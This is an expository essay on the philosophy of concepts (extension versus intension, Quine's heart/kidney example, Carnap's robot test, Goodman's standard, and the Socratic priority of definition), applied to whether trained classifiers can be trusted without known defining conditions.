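# Knowing what a concept applies to and knowing why: extension, defining conditions and trust in classifiers

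## Extension, intension and definition

In logic and the philosophy of language, the extension of a concept is the set of all things it applies to, and its intension is the properties that determine whether a thing belongs to that set. The extension of "dog" contains every dog, and its intension is whatever makes them dogs. People often know one well without the other. A child can pick out dogs for years without being able to say what a dog is, and a student can memorise the definition of a rare mineral but fail to recognise a sample. This gap now matters in practice because engineers train systems to sort photographs, scans and documents into categories from examples alone, often very accurately, without anyone having to write down what defines a category. This raises the questions of whether a person, an animal or a machine that gets the extension right understands the concept, and whether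 anyone may rely on the sorting before knowing the defining conditions.

The square numbers are a convenient first example because the concept is not vague. One can list them (0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on) or give a rule: a number is a square if and only if it is some integer multiplied by itself. The list shows part of the extension, and the rule states an intension. Since the list never ends, its writer has to stop somewhere, and a reader who continues it must already have guessed a rule.

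The rule gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A condition is necessary for a concept when everything under the concept meets it, and sufficient when nothing outside the concept meets it. Squares never end in 2, 3, 7 or 8, so ending in some other digit is necessary for being a square, but it is not sufficient, since 10 ends in 0 and is not a square. Being a fourth power (the product of four copies of the same integer, such as 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) is sufficient but not necessary, since every fourth power is a square but the square 9 is not a fourth power. Several necessary conditions can also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone, as with "unmarried", "adult" and "male" for "bachelor". *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient, the traditional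 definition of a Cockney as someone born within the sound of Bow Bells.

A concept can have more than one such condition. For example, the sums of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 are exactly the squares: 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on (with 0 as the sum of no odd numbers). "Integer times itself" and "sum of the first n odd numbers" are therefore coextensive, meaning they apply to exactly the same things.

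### Two senses of "intension"

The word "intension" has two current uses. In the older one, an intension is a property, or a bundle of properties, that a word connotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces this use through the "comprehension" of the Port-Royal Logic, John Stuart Mill's "connotation" and Gottlob Frege's *Sinn*, or sense. The logician Rudolf Carnap still used the word in a similar way in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), where he took the extension of a predicate to be the class of individuals it applies to, and its intension to be the property it expresses.

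The same book contains the materials for the other use. Carnap described a possible state of the world by a "state-description", a set of sentences that contains, for every basic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation. From a predicate's meaning and a state-description, one can work out which things the predicate applies to in that state. So a meaning assigns an extension to each possible state, as a mathematical function does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap allowed that one may identify intensions with such functions where that is useful, but need not. In *General Semantics*, the philosopher David Lewis (1970) identified them outright and called the functions "Carnapian intensions".

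A concept can be represented by a function *I* that takes a situation *w* and gives *I*(*w*), the set of things the concept applies to in *w*. For "person in this room", *I*(*w*) has three members if three people are in the room in *w*, and none if the room is empty. Two concepts are coextensive if their functions give the same set for the actual situation. They have the same intension, in the functional sense, if their functions give the same set for every possible situation. Lewis let the input include a time, a place, a speaker and several other items as well as a possible world, because the truth of "here there are tigers" depends on where someone says it. He also allowed any pairing of situations with sets, even one that follows no simple rule or that nobody could state.

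The square numbers show how the two senses of intension differ. Arithmetic is the same in every possible situation, so "integer times itself" and "sum of the first so many odd numbers" have the same functional intension. In the older sense their intensions differ, as anyone who checks a number by both methods can see. Lewis observed that all tautologies (sentences true whatever the facts) have the same function, and that it would be absurd to give them all the same meaning. The philosopher John Perry, in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, points out that the functional account allows only one necessary proposition, so a person who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 would seem to know every truth of mathematics.

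In another respect the functional sense is more demanding, because it settles every possible case, and few people have a list of properties that does so. Questions about which features a machine uses to sort things usually concern the older sense, since two machines could give identical answers to every input but reach them from different features.

### Conditions, lists and pointing

A definition by conditions states what a thing must be like, and it may take the form of a recipe. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce defined lithium by telling the reader which minerals to look for and how to grind, dissolve and electrolyse them until a pinkish silvery globule appears. This is still a definition by conditions because it identifies lithium by how it behaves, without providing a sample.

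The same word can have quite different kinds of defining conditions. John Locke distinguished the "nominal essence" of gold, the idea people attach to the name (yellow, heavy, malleable, fusible), from its "real essence", the inner constitution on which those qualities depend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a lexicographer looks for the nominal essence and a chemist for the real one. Someone who asks for "the defining conditions" of a disease or a species may mean either, and the answers can differ considerably.

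A definition by listing names every member of the extension. This works for the days of the week, but it is impractical for dogs and impossible for the squares.

Pointing at examples, which philosophers call ostensive definition, needs neither a rule nor a complete list. In *Extensions and Intensions*, an essay for general readers, Yudkowsky (2008) explains "red" by pointing to a stop sign, a shirt, some blood and a business card, and then, to be strict, to the sky while saying "No". He calls this "extensional definition", but several of his readers corrected the term because a handful of examples is only a small part of the extension. A few examples can also fit several meanings. Yudkowsky notes that a learner who sees one tiger and hears the word may take it to mean "dangerous animal", "male tiger" or "yellow thing". Pointing succeeds when the learner's habits and surroundings rule out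 the unwanted meanings.

A stipulative definition gives a term a new meaning. It makes no claim about earlier usage, so it cannot misdescribe that usage. A descriptive definition tries to capture how people already use a term, so, unlike a stipulative one, it can fit that usage well or badly, and people can check it against cases.

### The range of cases

Extensional adequacy is the extent to which a definition or classifier picks out the same things as a concept over a stated range of cases. The range matters because the same rule can be more accurate over one range than another. For example, the rule "call a whole number a square unless it ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8" is right for every number from 0 to 4. From 0 to 9, it is right for eight of the ten numbers, because it wrongly accepts 5 and 6. From 0 to 99, it accepts sixty numbers, only ten of which are squares, so it is right half the time.

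For a finite range, the level of agreement between definition and concept is the number of cases on which they agree divided by the total number of cases. If some cases occur more often than others, weighting them by frequency gives the probability of agreement on a case drawn at random with those frequencies. A classifier's published accuracy estimates that probability for the mixture of cases its engineers tested.

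Three ranges of cases come up repeatedly: those someone has observed, all actual cases (including those nobody has met yet), and all possible cases. Carnap (1955) goes through them in turn in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*. He imagines a linguist who knows no German and studies how one speaker, Karl, uses the word *Hund*. By asking about one observed thing after another, the linguist finds the things to which Karl applies the word, those to which he refuses it, and those that remain doubtful. The linguist can then guess at Karl's answers for everything else in the universe. Nobody could verify this hypothesis completely, but any single instance of it can be tested.

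Carnap illustrates the role of possible cases with the German word *Pferd*. One dictionary translates it as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, both translations apply to the same actual animals, and the linguist can't decide between them by pointing at real ones. But the linguist can describe a horse-like creature with one horn in the middle of its forehead and ask Karl whether he would call it a *Pferd*. Carnap allows any case that can be described without contradiction, including those that the laws of nature exclude, such as liquid iron at 60 degrees Fahrenheit.

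The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definition "extensionally adequate" if it has no actual counterexamples and "intensionally adequate" if it has no possible ones. Both terms concern what a definition applies to, so even an intensionally adequate definition may not give a word's sense. "The first President of the United States" picks out George Washington among actual people but not in every possible case, because someone else might have held the office first. "H₂O" fits water in every possible case, according to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, but it does not give the sense of the ordinary word, which people used competently before they had any chemistry.

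Many arguments about definitions and classifiers are really about the range of cases being considered. An engineer may report 99 per cent accuracy on photographs from five hospitals, a critic may describe a strange case that the system would get wrong, and both may be correct.

### Sorting by the same conditions

Two parties can agree on results but reach them in different ways. Intensional similarity is the degree to which two definitions, people or systems sort by the same conditions. Suppose two foragers bring home the same mushrooms. One goes by cap colour, gills and smell, and the other by cap colour, gills and the kind of tree nearby, so they share much of their method. A third forager, who picks everything inside a certain fence, may bring home the same mushrooms but share none of that method. Counting shared conditions is a crude measure, because conditions can carry different weights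 and one may imply another, but it shows why intensional similarity comes in degrees.

Carnap reports that his opponents W. V. Quine and Morton White expected any clear account of intension to yield a concept of degree at best. Carnap defended intensions as a proper subject of empirical study, but his own example gives their expectation some support. Karl hardly ever hesitates over whether to apply *Mensch* (human being) to an animal now living, but he may have no answer ready for a creature halfway between man and dog, because he has never needed one. Where his condition for applying the word is vague, no one else's can match it exactly.

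Machines can also have intensions in this sense. Carnap defined the intension of a predicate for a speaker as the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the predicate to it. He then replaced the speaker with a robot that inspects an object, or reads a description on a punched card, and answers yes or no, or gives no answer. An investigator can find the robot's condition by testing inputs. With a blueprint, the investigator can calculate the robot's answers, including its answer for a unicorn, which nobody could show it. Carnap thought calculation the more powerful method because it can give a general result, whereas each trial covers only one case.

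### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a system that assigns each input to a category. Some classifiers follow rules that a programmer wrote, while trained classifiers get their behaviour from labelled examples. To train one to recognise dogs, engineers might collect ten thousand photographs that people have marked "dog" or "no dog". They choose a formula that turns the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each category, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters are more or less random and the scores are useless. A training program runs labelled photographs through the formula and computes an error, which is large when the correct category scored low. It calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter slightly to reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The engineers then freeze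 the parameters and check the system on labelled photographs they had kept out of training. In use, the classifier gives each new photograph the category with the highest score.

This procedure does not require a definition of "dog", although the people who labelled the examples may have used one. Labelling is in effect a very large-scale version of pointing at examples, including saying "No" to those that are not dogs. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples come from, together with how frequent each case is. If most of the dogs in it happen to stand on grass, a formula that responds to grass will also reduce the error. Grass is then a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the category in the training data but does not define it.

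### Three claims

Three claims about extensions are easily confused. The identity claim is that two different concepts can have the same extension, as in Quine's pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". The grasp claim is that sorting things correctly is not enough to grasp a concept, that is, to understand or possess it. The trust claim is that nobody can trust a concept's extension until someone knows the necessary and sufficient conditions for the concept to apply.

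A person can accept some of these and reject others without contradiction. Carnap is a good illustration for the identity claim and the trust claim. He held that many different properties, possibly infinitely many, fit any given extension, even if one takes the whole world as the region surveyed. He also held that a linguist faced with an undescribed language first finds out which objects a word denotes and only later determines its intension, and that the findings about extension carry no more than the ordinary uncertainty of empirical science. That is to accept the identity claim and to do without the trust claim. (Karl, admittedly, already knows the word. It is the linguist who manages without the condition.)

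Other combinations are just as coherent. A truffle hunter may rely on a dog with a long record of success without ever having wondered what defines a truffle, and still deny that the dog has the concept of one. She accepts the grasp claim and rejects the trust claim. Someone else may think that understanding a concept is just sorting correctly in every possible case, but insist that only the defining conditions could show that a sorter will get untried cases right. A philosopher who treats coextensive concepts as the same concept can still expect a person who grasps it to be able to give reasons as well as verdicts.

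The trust claim does not specify the range of cases on which a system is to be trusted. Trusting it on next week's scans from the same hospital is different from trusting it on every possible scan. The claim also does not specify whether the sorter, the person relying on the sorting, or just someone, no matter who, has to know the conditions. Even requiring that someone know them is demanding for a word like "game", for which nobody has produced a definition that most others accept.

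## Concepts that apply to the same things

One pair of coextensive concepts is enough to establish the identity claim, provided the two concepts really are distinct. The usual pair comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) described the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning".

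He was wise to write "perhaps". A patient on dialysis may have a heart and no kidneys at all, because surgeons have removed them. The example works better if the terms describe kinds of animal, and even then a zoologist might object that an insect has a pumping vessel that passes for a heart but no true kidney. Philosophers usually pretend that the match is perfect, since any other accidental match would serve the argument equally well. Granting the match, the argument runs as follows:

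1. All actual creatures with hearts have kidneys, and all actual creatures with kidneys have hearts.
2. There could have been a creature with a heart and no kidney.
3. If "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" expressed a single concept, they would apply to the same creatures in every possible situation.
4. They therefore express two concepts, although the two have the same extension.

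The possible creature could simply be an animal that pumps its blood with a heart and gets rid of waste through its skin. 3:16 AM's *Note on Williamson and Fine on Hyperintensionality and Education* uses such an animal to explain why some philosophers, whom it calls intensionalists, compare two properties across all possible cases. If the functions *I* and *J* represent the two concepts, then *I*(*w*) and *J*(*w*) are the same set when *w* is the actual situation, but *I*(*w*) has an extra member when *w* contains the animal without a kidney.

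How people find things out also gives a reason to think that terms can apply to the same things but differ in meaning. In an example Quine takes from Gottlob Frege, astronomers had to learn by observation that the Evening Star and the Morning Star are both the planet Venus. If the two names had meant the same thing, thinking about their meanings would have been enough. Anatomists likewise had to open animals to learn that the ones with hearts are the ones with kidneys. This argument depends on a sharp distinction between what people can learn by reflection and what they can learn only by observation, and Quine's paper attacks that distinction.

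### Triangular and trilateral

A triangular figure has three angles, and a trilateral figure has three sides. Among closed, straight-sided figures on a flat surface, every triangular figure is trilateral and vice versa. This is because each side has two ends and two of these ends meet at each angle, so a figure has as many angles as sides.

The proof does not rely on how the world happens to be, so nobody can consistently describe a figure that is triangular and not trilateral. "Triangular" and "trilateral" therefore have the same extension in every possible situation, which gives them the same intension in the functional sense. We could use possible cases to distinguish the concepts in the heart and kidney example, but we can't do that here, so anyone who counts triangular and trilateral as two concepts has to find some other difference between them.

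Many philosophers look for the difference between such concepts in what people can believe or discover. A pupil may measure the sides of a triangle, find them equal, and still need a proof that the angles are equal too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) compares "equilateral triangles are equiangular" with "2 + 2 = 4". Both sentences are true in every possible situation, but only the first is about triangles. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" apply to the same figures, but "equilateral" and "equiangular" on their own do not. A rhombus can have equal sides and unequal angles, and an oblong has equal angles and unequal sides. "Side" and "angle" also apply to different things, although "three-sided" and "three-angled" do not.

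A concept is called "hyperintensional" if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent contents. Cresswell introduced the word in 1975 with a narrower meaning, to describe places in a sentence where swapping logically equivalent expressions can make a true sentence false. Belief is a common example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when told they have a 40 per cent chance of getting a job than when told they have a 60 per cent chance of not getting it.

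According to *Carnap's Semantics in Retrospect*, Rudolf Carnap's *Meaning and Necessity* did not analyse intensional concepts far enough to treat belief sentences convincingly, and possible-worlds semantics later supplied the missing analysis. But that analysis raises Perry's problem about mathematical knowledge again. It counts a person as knowing whatever is true in every situation her knowledge leaves open. Anything that follows from what she knows is also true in all those situations, so she counts as knowing that too. If Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, then everyone who knows the axioms counts as knowing the conjecture, even though no one has proved it.

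Kit Fine (1994) argued that two descriptions can necessarily apply to the same things and still differ in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Socrates. Necessarily, every human belongs to some set, so anyone who is human is also "human and a member of a set". But while Socrates is essentially human, if anyone is, he is not essentially "human and a member of a set", because belonging to sets seems to have no part in what he is.

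How finely to divide concepts is an open question. "Woodchuck" and "whistle-pig" name the same animal, though a person may need a zoologist to tell her so. If every discovery of that kind showed that there were two concepts, each new name would add a new concept, and no two words would be synonyms. There is a stronger case that "triangular" and "trilateral" express different concepts, because a person applies one by counting corners and the other by counting sides, whereas she can recognise the animal in exactly the same way under either name.

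Some philosophers resist the finer division. In *Hyperintensionality*, a debate in The Philosophers' Magazine, Timothy Williamson's opponent separates a view about the world from a view about language. On the view about the world, two properties that necessarily apply to the same things are the same property. Someone can accept this and still hold that there are two concepts, since being three-cornered and being three-sided could be one property that people think of in two ways. Even someone who counts only one concept here can accept that different concepts can apply to the same things, because the accidental match between having a heart and having kidneys is enough to show that. The triangle example affects whether a sorter's answers to every possible case could settle which concept it uses.

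### Goodman's standard for a definition

Nelson Goodman thought that a good definition need not have the same intension, or even the same extension, as the term it defines. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), he wanted to show how a few basic objects and one basic relation could define everything else in a system, so he needed a standard for judging the definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains his standard with an example from Alfred North Whitehead, who analysed the points of geometry in terms of other things. One can define a point as a certain class of straight lines, roughly all the lines that pass through it, or as an infinite set of ever smaller spheres with the same centre. No class of lines is a set of spheres, so the two definitions pick out different objects.

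Goodman accepted both definitions of a point, because each preserves the relations between points and everything else in the geometry. For example, "point *P* lies on line *L*" becomes "*L* is a member of *P*" on the first definition and "*L* passes through every sphere in *P*" on the second. All three sentences are true in the same cases, since a line that misses the centre also misses any sphere that is small enough. A mathematician could therefore prove the same theorems with either definition.

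A definition that applies to exactly the right things easily meets Goodman's standard. Triangular figures can be defined as three-sided ones, and creatures with kidneys as creatures with hearts, provided that every creature with either organ also has the other. The imagined animal that gets rid of waste through its skin would not count against the second definition, because the standard covers only things that exist.

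In "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949), Goodman argued, without appealing to possible situations, that words can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning. Nothing is a unicorn and nothing is a centaur, so both words have an empty extension. But there are many unicorn-pictures, and most of them are not centaur-pictures. Goodman called the extension of a word its primary extension and the extensions of compounds such as "unicorn-picture" its secondary extensions. He proposed that two words have the same meaning only if they have the same primary and secondary extensions.

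This test turned out to be very strict. The phrase "a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description. A similar phrase can be built for any two terms, so Goodman concluded that no two terms have exactly the same meaning and that likeness of meaning is a matter of degree. Two terms that only such contrived phrases can separate are closer in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur". *A reconception of meaning* rejects this argument on the ground that it amounts to allowing quotation marks, which trivially separate any two terms, since "bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" has more. Another worry is that, since no one has seen a unicorn, a person seems to need to know what "unicorn" means before sorting unicorn-pictures from centaur-pictures.

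### Quine's doubt

Quine objects to the phrase "could have been" in the claim that there could have been a creature with a heart and no kidney. He describes a language that consists of predicates, words such as "not", "and" and "or", and ways to say "every" and "some". He thinks this language is adequate for classical mathematics and, with a few exceptions, for science. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and every creature with a kidney has a heart, a speaker can replace "creature with a heart" with "creature with a kidney" in any true sentence of this language, or the reverse, and the sentence stays true.

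To separate the concept of a creature with a heart from that of a creature with kidneys, a speaker has to add a word such as "necessarily". "Necessarily, all creatures with hearts have hearts" is true, but "necessarily, all creatures with hearts have kidneys" is false. Quine asks what "necessarily" means here. The usual answer is that it applies to sentences that are analytic, or true by virtue of their meanings. But then anyone who uses the word to explain sameness of meaning is relying on the idea they set out to explain. Quine compares this reasoning to "a closed curve in space".

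Carnap's state-descriptions do not provide a way out, in Quine's view. They treat the basic sentences of a language as independent of each other, so one of them may contain both "John is a bachelor" and "John is married". To exclude it, one must already know that the meanings of the two sentences conflict. (Quine did not accuse Carnap of missing this, and thought that he had devised state-descriptions mainly to clarify probability and induction.)

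None of this shows that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" express the same concept. If Quine is right, there is no clear standard for deciding whether they do, and his own remark that they are unlike in meaning uses the vocabulary of the view he is attacking. He makes that remark early in the paper, before the attack begins.

Quine writes that, for most purposes, agreement in extension is as close to synonymy as we need. If a definition gets every case right, he would presumably accept it as true and see no clear further question about whether it gives the meaning. He also accepts definitions that scientists and philosophers introduce to sharpen a vague word, as long as they preserve the word's use in contexts where that use is already clear and useful. Two definitions may do this equally well and differ everywhere else without either being wrong.

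### Carnap's test for intensions

Quine wanted anyone who used intensions to show what difference they make to the way people speak. Carnap thought a concept of formal semantics could be fruitful without such backing, but he supplied it because it might be a simpler way to answer the objections. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* he contrasts two positions. On the extensionalist thesis, a linguist who has established a word's extension may assign the word any property that fits that extension. Simplicity may guide the choice, but there is no fact for the linguist to get wrong. Carnap finds this thesis in Quine, who had written that, without a definition of synonymy, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". Carnap defends the intensionalist thesis, on which a dictionary entry is a hypothesis about a speaker, and observations can count for or against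 it.

Carnap's most effective example is a pair of German words, *Einhorn* (unicorn) and *Kobold* (goblin). Both have an empty extension. If only extension mattered, a dictionary that translated *Einhorn* as "goblin" and *Kobold* as "unicorn" would be as good as the usual ones. An extensionalist would have to attribute the preference for the usual translations to a habit of dictionary writers. Carnap asks whether an ordinary person who had learned both languages by using them, without lessons or dictionaries, would accept the swapped translations, and clearly such a person would not.

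The example is less damaging to an extensionalist like Goodman, who can point out that the pictures German speakers call *Einhorn* pictures are different from those they call *Kobold* pictures. Both the pictures and the speakers' remarks about them exist. Carnap himself suggests that a linguist might show the speaker a picture of a unicorn.

In general, the linguist starts from things to which the speaker already applies the word and varies their size, shape, colour and so on to find out which variations the speaker allows. The linguist can describe the altered thing without claiming that it exists. Carnap expected the objection that ordinary people refuse to talk about things that do not exist. He replied that people talk about such things all the time, when they discuss plans, dreams, fairy tales or a report that may be false. A linguist could therefore ask whether an animal that has a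 heart and gets rid of its waste through its skin is a creature with a kidney. A speaker who says no, while agreeing that it has a heart, observably applies one of Quine's two terms and not the other. Carnap also cites the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, whose questionnaires asked people whether they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one sentence and reject another.

Carnap analysed the intension of a word for a speaker as a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way. One can discover a disposition by triggering it or by examining the thing that has it. An engineer can find out whether a car can reach a certain acceleration by driving it, or by studying the engine and calculating. Nobody in 1955 knew enough about the brain to calculate what a person would say, so Carnap considered his robot and its blueprint instead.

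The robot takes in objects at input A, descriptions at input B and the word under investigation at input C. The investigator uses the robot's blueprint and the laws of physics to work out which property an object at A must have for the robot to affirm the word, and which it must have for the robot to deny it. The boundary of the word's intension lies between the two, in the zone where the robot abstains. For a colour word, this zone may be quite narrow. Once the investigator has determined the approximate intensions of a few words, they can use those words to build descriptions for input B and calculate the robot's responses for other words that are harder to test with objects.

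The investigator needs the separate input for descriptions to test cases that the laws of nature exclude. Suppose the investigator tries to calculate what the robot would do if someone showed it iron that was liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit. The calculation already assumes that iron is solid at that temperature, since otherwise the robot's own cogwheels would melt. The two assumptions contradict each other, so any answer would follow from them. A card that describes liquid iron at 60 degrees avoids this problem, because the card is an ordinary object and the investigator only has to calculate what the robot does with it.

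### How far the test answers Quine

Carnap met Quine's demand with a test that uses a speaker's answers, which anyone can observe, and that can show the linguist to be wrong. It is therefore hard to deny that a translator can be right or wrong in the cases of unicorns and goblins, or hearts and kidneys.

But a speaker's answer does not show whether it comes from what he means by a word or from what he believes about the world. Suppose that Carnap's German speaker, Karl, refuses to call a horse-like animal a *Pferd* after learning that it lays eggs. Bearing live young may be part of what he means by the word. Or he may mean something looser, and be so sure that no horse lays eggs that he takes this animal for another species. Carnap tells the linguist to have Karl set aside his beliefs about the laws of nature and consider the case. That instruction helps only if Karl can separate what he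 means from what he believes, and Quine doubts that anyone can do so in general.

Carnap's robot keeps the meanings of its words separate from its factual knowledge, because Carnap designed it that way. When it reads the card about liquid iron, it reasons from the description alone and does not use the law that iron is solid at that temperature. The robot shows that the concept of intension can apply to something without any assumption about ideas in a mind, which was one of Carnap's aims, but it does not show that people separate meaning from factual knowledge.

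A similar difficulty affects Carnap's rule that the linguist may describe any case that is not self-contradictory. Quine had already objected that self-contradiction, in the broad sense that makes "married bachelor" a contradiction, needs explaining as much as analyticity does. This seldom matters in practice, since nobody thinks that a horse with a horn is a contradiction in terms. But it matters for a general definition of intension, where Carnap's account still depends on an idea that Quine would not accept.

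Carnap and Quine were closer on technical terms. Carnap observes that old chemistry books listed many properties of water or sulphuric acid without indicating which of them defined the substance. Chemists later defined compounds by their molecular formula, and elements by atomic weight, then by place in Mendeleyev's table, and later by the numbers of protons and neutrons. Carnap thought that such explicit rules made intensions steadily clearer. Quine allowed that when someone introduces a new sign purely as an abbreviation, it is perfectly clear why the sign and its definition are synonymous.

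Triangular and trilateral figures show a limit to Carnap's method that is unrelated to Quine. A linguist who asks Karl about every figure that anyone could consistently describe will get the same answers for "three-angled" as for "three-sided". By Carnap's definition, the two terms are then synonymous for Karl, provided he makes no mistakes. Yet Carnap complained that the extensionalists left the linguist free to choose among many properties that fit the same actual things. If, as Fine supposes, many properties also fit the same possible things, the linguist is again free to choose. For a robot, the linguist could use the blueprint to decide, since it would show whether the machine counts corners or sides. But Carnap used the blueprint only to calculate the robot's responses, so he would not have counted this as a difference in intension.

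### Two concepts and the people who use them

Even if the identity claim is true, and "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are two concepts, it doesn't show which of them a person grasps. Imagine a vet who has to find all the animals with kidneys in a collection and does it by listening for heartbeats. If the match is perfect, she makes no mistakes. Her results would be the same whether she knows all about kidneys and finds the stethoscope convenient, or has no idea what a kidney is and is following instructions.

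The identity claim doesn't establish the grasp claim without a further premise about what having a concept involves. Someone who thinks that grasping a concept is just being able to pick out the right things can accept that there are two concepts here and say that the vet has grasped both. The further premise might be that a person who has the concept of a kidney must be able to think of something as having a kidney, which no amount of correct sorting guarantees. Jerry Fodor used coextensive concepts in an argument of this kind against the view that having a concept is being able to sort by it.

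## Whether the definition must be known before the examples

A version of the trust claim appears in dialogues Plato wrote in the fourth century BC. In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for the murder of a hired labourer. His relatives call the prosecution impious, but he is sure it is pious. Cohen explains in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* that Socrates asks for a definition because he wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be certain that he is not acting impiously.

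Euthyphro first answers that piety is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even if the wrongdoer is his father. Socrates replies that he asked for the single form that makes all pious things pious, not for one or two examples. He wants to use that form as a standard, calling an act pious if it is like the form and impious if it is not.

In the *Meno*, Socrates says that he cannot tell whether virtue is teachable because he does not know what virtue is. Meno offers a list, with one virtue for a man and another for a woman, and Socrates compares the list to a swarm of bees. In the Perseus translation, Meno agrees that bees may differ in size or beauty but do not differ as bees. Socrates wants to know what the virtues similarly have in common.

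A condition that merely fits all the right cases would not satisfy Socrates. When Euthyphro later proposes that the pious is what all the gods love, Socrates gets him to agree that the gods love pious acts because they are pious, so their love cannot be what makes the acts pious. This objection does not depend on finding a pious act that some god dislikes, so someone who always knew what the gods loved might still sort acts correctly. Socrates wants a definition for judging cases and for explaining them, and only explaining them requires more than the right extension.

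### The priority of definition

Scholars draw a principle called the priority of definition from passages like these. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, states it for the virtues and their components as the claim that someone who does not know what F is cannot know, for any x, whether x is an instance of F. His best evidence is in the *Hippias Major*, where Socrates says he was criticising some parts of speeches as ugly and praising others as beautiful when someone asked how he could know which were which, since he could not say what the beautiful is. Wolfsdorf takes the rude questioner to be Socrates himself.

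The principle differs slightly from the trust claim. Under the principle, the judge himself must know the definition, whereas the trust claim might be met if someone else knows it. The principle also implies only that a judge without the definition lacks knowledge, and people often have good reason to trust a judgement that falls short of knowledge.

The British philosopher Peter Geach attacked the principle in a 1966 paper on the *Euthyphro*. He took Socrates to hold that nobody can know they are applying a term correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use for finding out what the term means. Geach thought the demand for a criterion was wrong: "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms". Two people can start from acts they agree are pious and look for a criterion that fits them, or start from an agreed criterion and use it to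 judge an act. If they agree on neither, they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by "pious". Refusing examples would therefore deprive Socrates of the usual way to find the definition he asks for. Geach called the principle the "Socratic fallacy", and the name is still used, although it describes more a doubtful principle than a faulty inference.

### Whether Socrates held the principle

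In the *Laches*, Socrates lists several kinds of courageous people and asks what they have in common, which would be odd if he thought nobody could recognise a courageous person without a definition.

Gregory Vlastos (1985) and John Beversluis (1987) concluded that the Socrates of Plato's earliest dialogues did not hold the principle. They assigned the *Hippias Major* and the *Meno* to a later, transitional group, perhaps from a time when Plato was growing interested in mathematics, where definitions do come first. They argued that Socrates needs a definition in the *Euthyphro* only because prosecuting one's father is so controversial. Their account requires Socrates' method to change between the two groups of dialogues, and Wolfsdorf objects that it does not. Socrates also says at the end of *Republic* I that he cannot know whether justice is a virtue until he knows what justice is. Vlastos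 and Beversluis count that book as early, so they have to treat the remark as a later addition.

Hugh Benson thinks that Socrates held the principle and never broke it. On his view, when people claim to know what a virtue is, Socrates checks whether their beliefs are consistent. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the scholarship, describes this as a reply to Vlastos: Socratic questioning can expose a conflict among beliefs but cannot refute an ethical claim. Euthyphro, for example, believes at one point that the pious is what the gods love, and also that the gods quarrel about right and wrong. Together these beliefs imply that some acts are both pious and impious, and Socrates can point this out without knowing that any particular act is pious. Wolfsdorf answers that Socrates also searches for definitions jointly with the people he questions, and sometimes proposes them himself.

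Another possibility is that Socrates starts from beliefs. William Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepts that Plato was committed to the priority of definition and calls it a "perfectly innocent consequence" of his theory of knowledge. For Plato, knowing something includes being able to explain it, so a person who picks out pious acts but cannot say what makes them pious may have true beliefs about them, but not knowledge. In a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, Prior compares the search for a definition to any work of classification. The classifier gathers alleged examples, reasonably confident that some are genuine, and develops a criterion from them. The classifier then removes the false ones, and only at that stage has knowledge rather than confidence.

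Prior's reply answers Geach's charge, but it weakens the link between the principle and trust. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a true belief about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way. Knowledge is better because it is stable, while an unexplained belief tends to be lost. Someone could therefore deny that Euthyphro knows anything about piety and still take his advice, if they had reason to think his beliefs were mostly true.

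Wolfsdorf doubts that Socrates had such a reason for his own starting points. A scientist who infers a criterion from specimens needs most of them to be genuine, but Socrates seldom collects specimens. Of the twenty-five definitions Wolfsdorf counts in six dialogues, only the one in the *Laches* leads to a search of that kind. Socrates usually uses an example to refute a definition. When Charmides defines self-control as modesty, Socrates mentions a beggar, for whom modesty is not a good thing. That refutes Charmides only if self-control is always good, which Socrates assumes. In an earlier paper, *Socrates' Pursuit of Definitions*, Wolfsdorf says that such assumptions may rest on self-evidence, reputable opinion, experience or deduction. In the later paper, he finds no compelling reason in the dialogues to believe them.

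### Criteria, cases and the regress

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm put the choice in general terms in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973). Suppose someone has a pile of apples and wants to separate the good ones from the bad. This is easy if she has a reliable test for a good apple. But to find out whether a test is reliable, she has to check whether it accepts the good apples and rejects the bad ones, and she can't do that unless she can already tell them apart.

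Chisholm was concerned with which beliefs amount to knowledge. He called people who start from a criterion "methodists" and people who start from cases "particularists". A sceptic says that the criterion and the cases each depend on already having the other, and gives up on both. The priority of definition is a strict methodism about the virtues. Geach leans towards particularism, though he allows a discussion to start from an agreed criterion if there is one.

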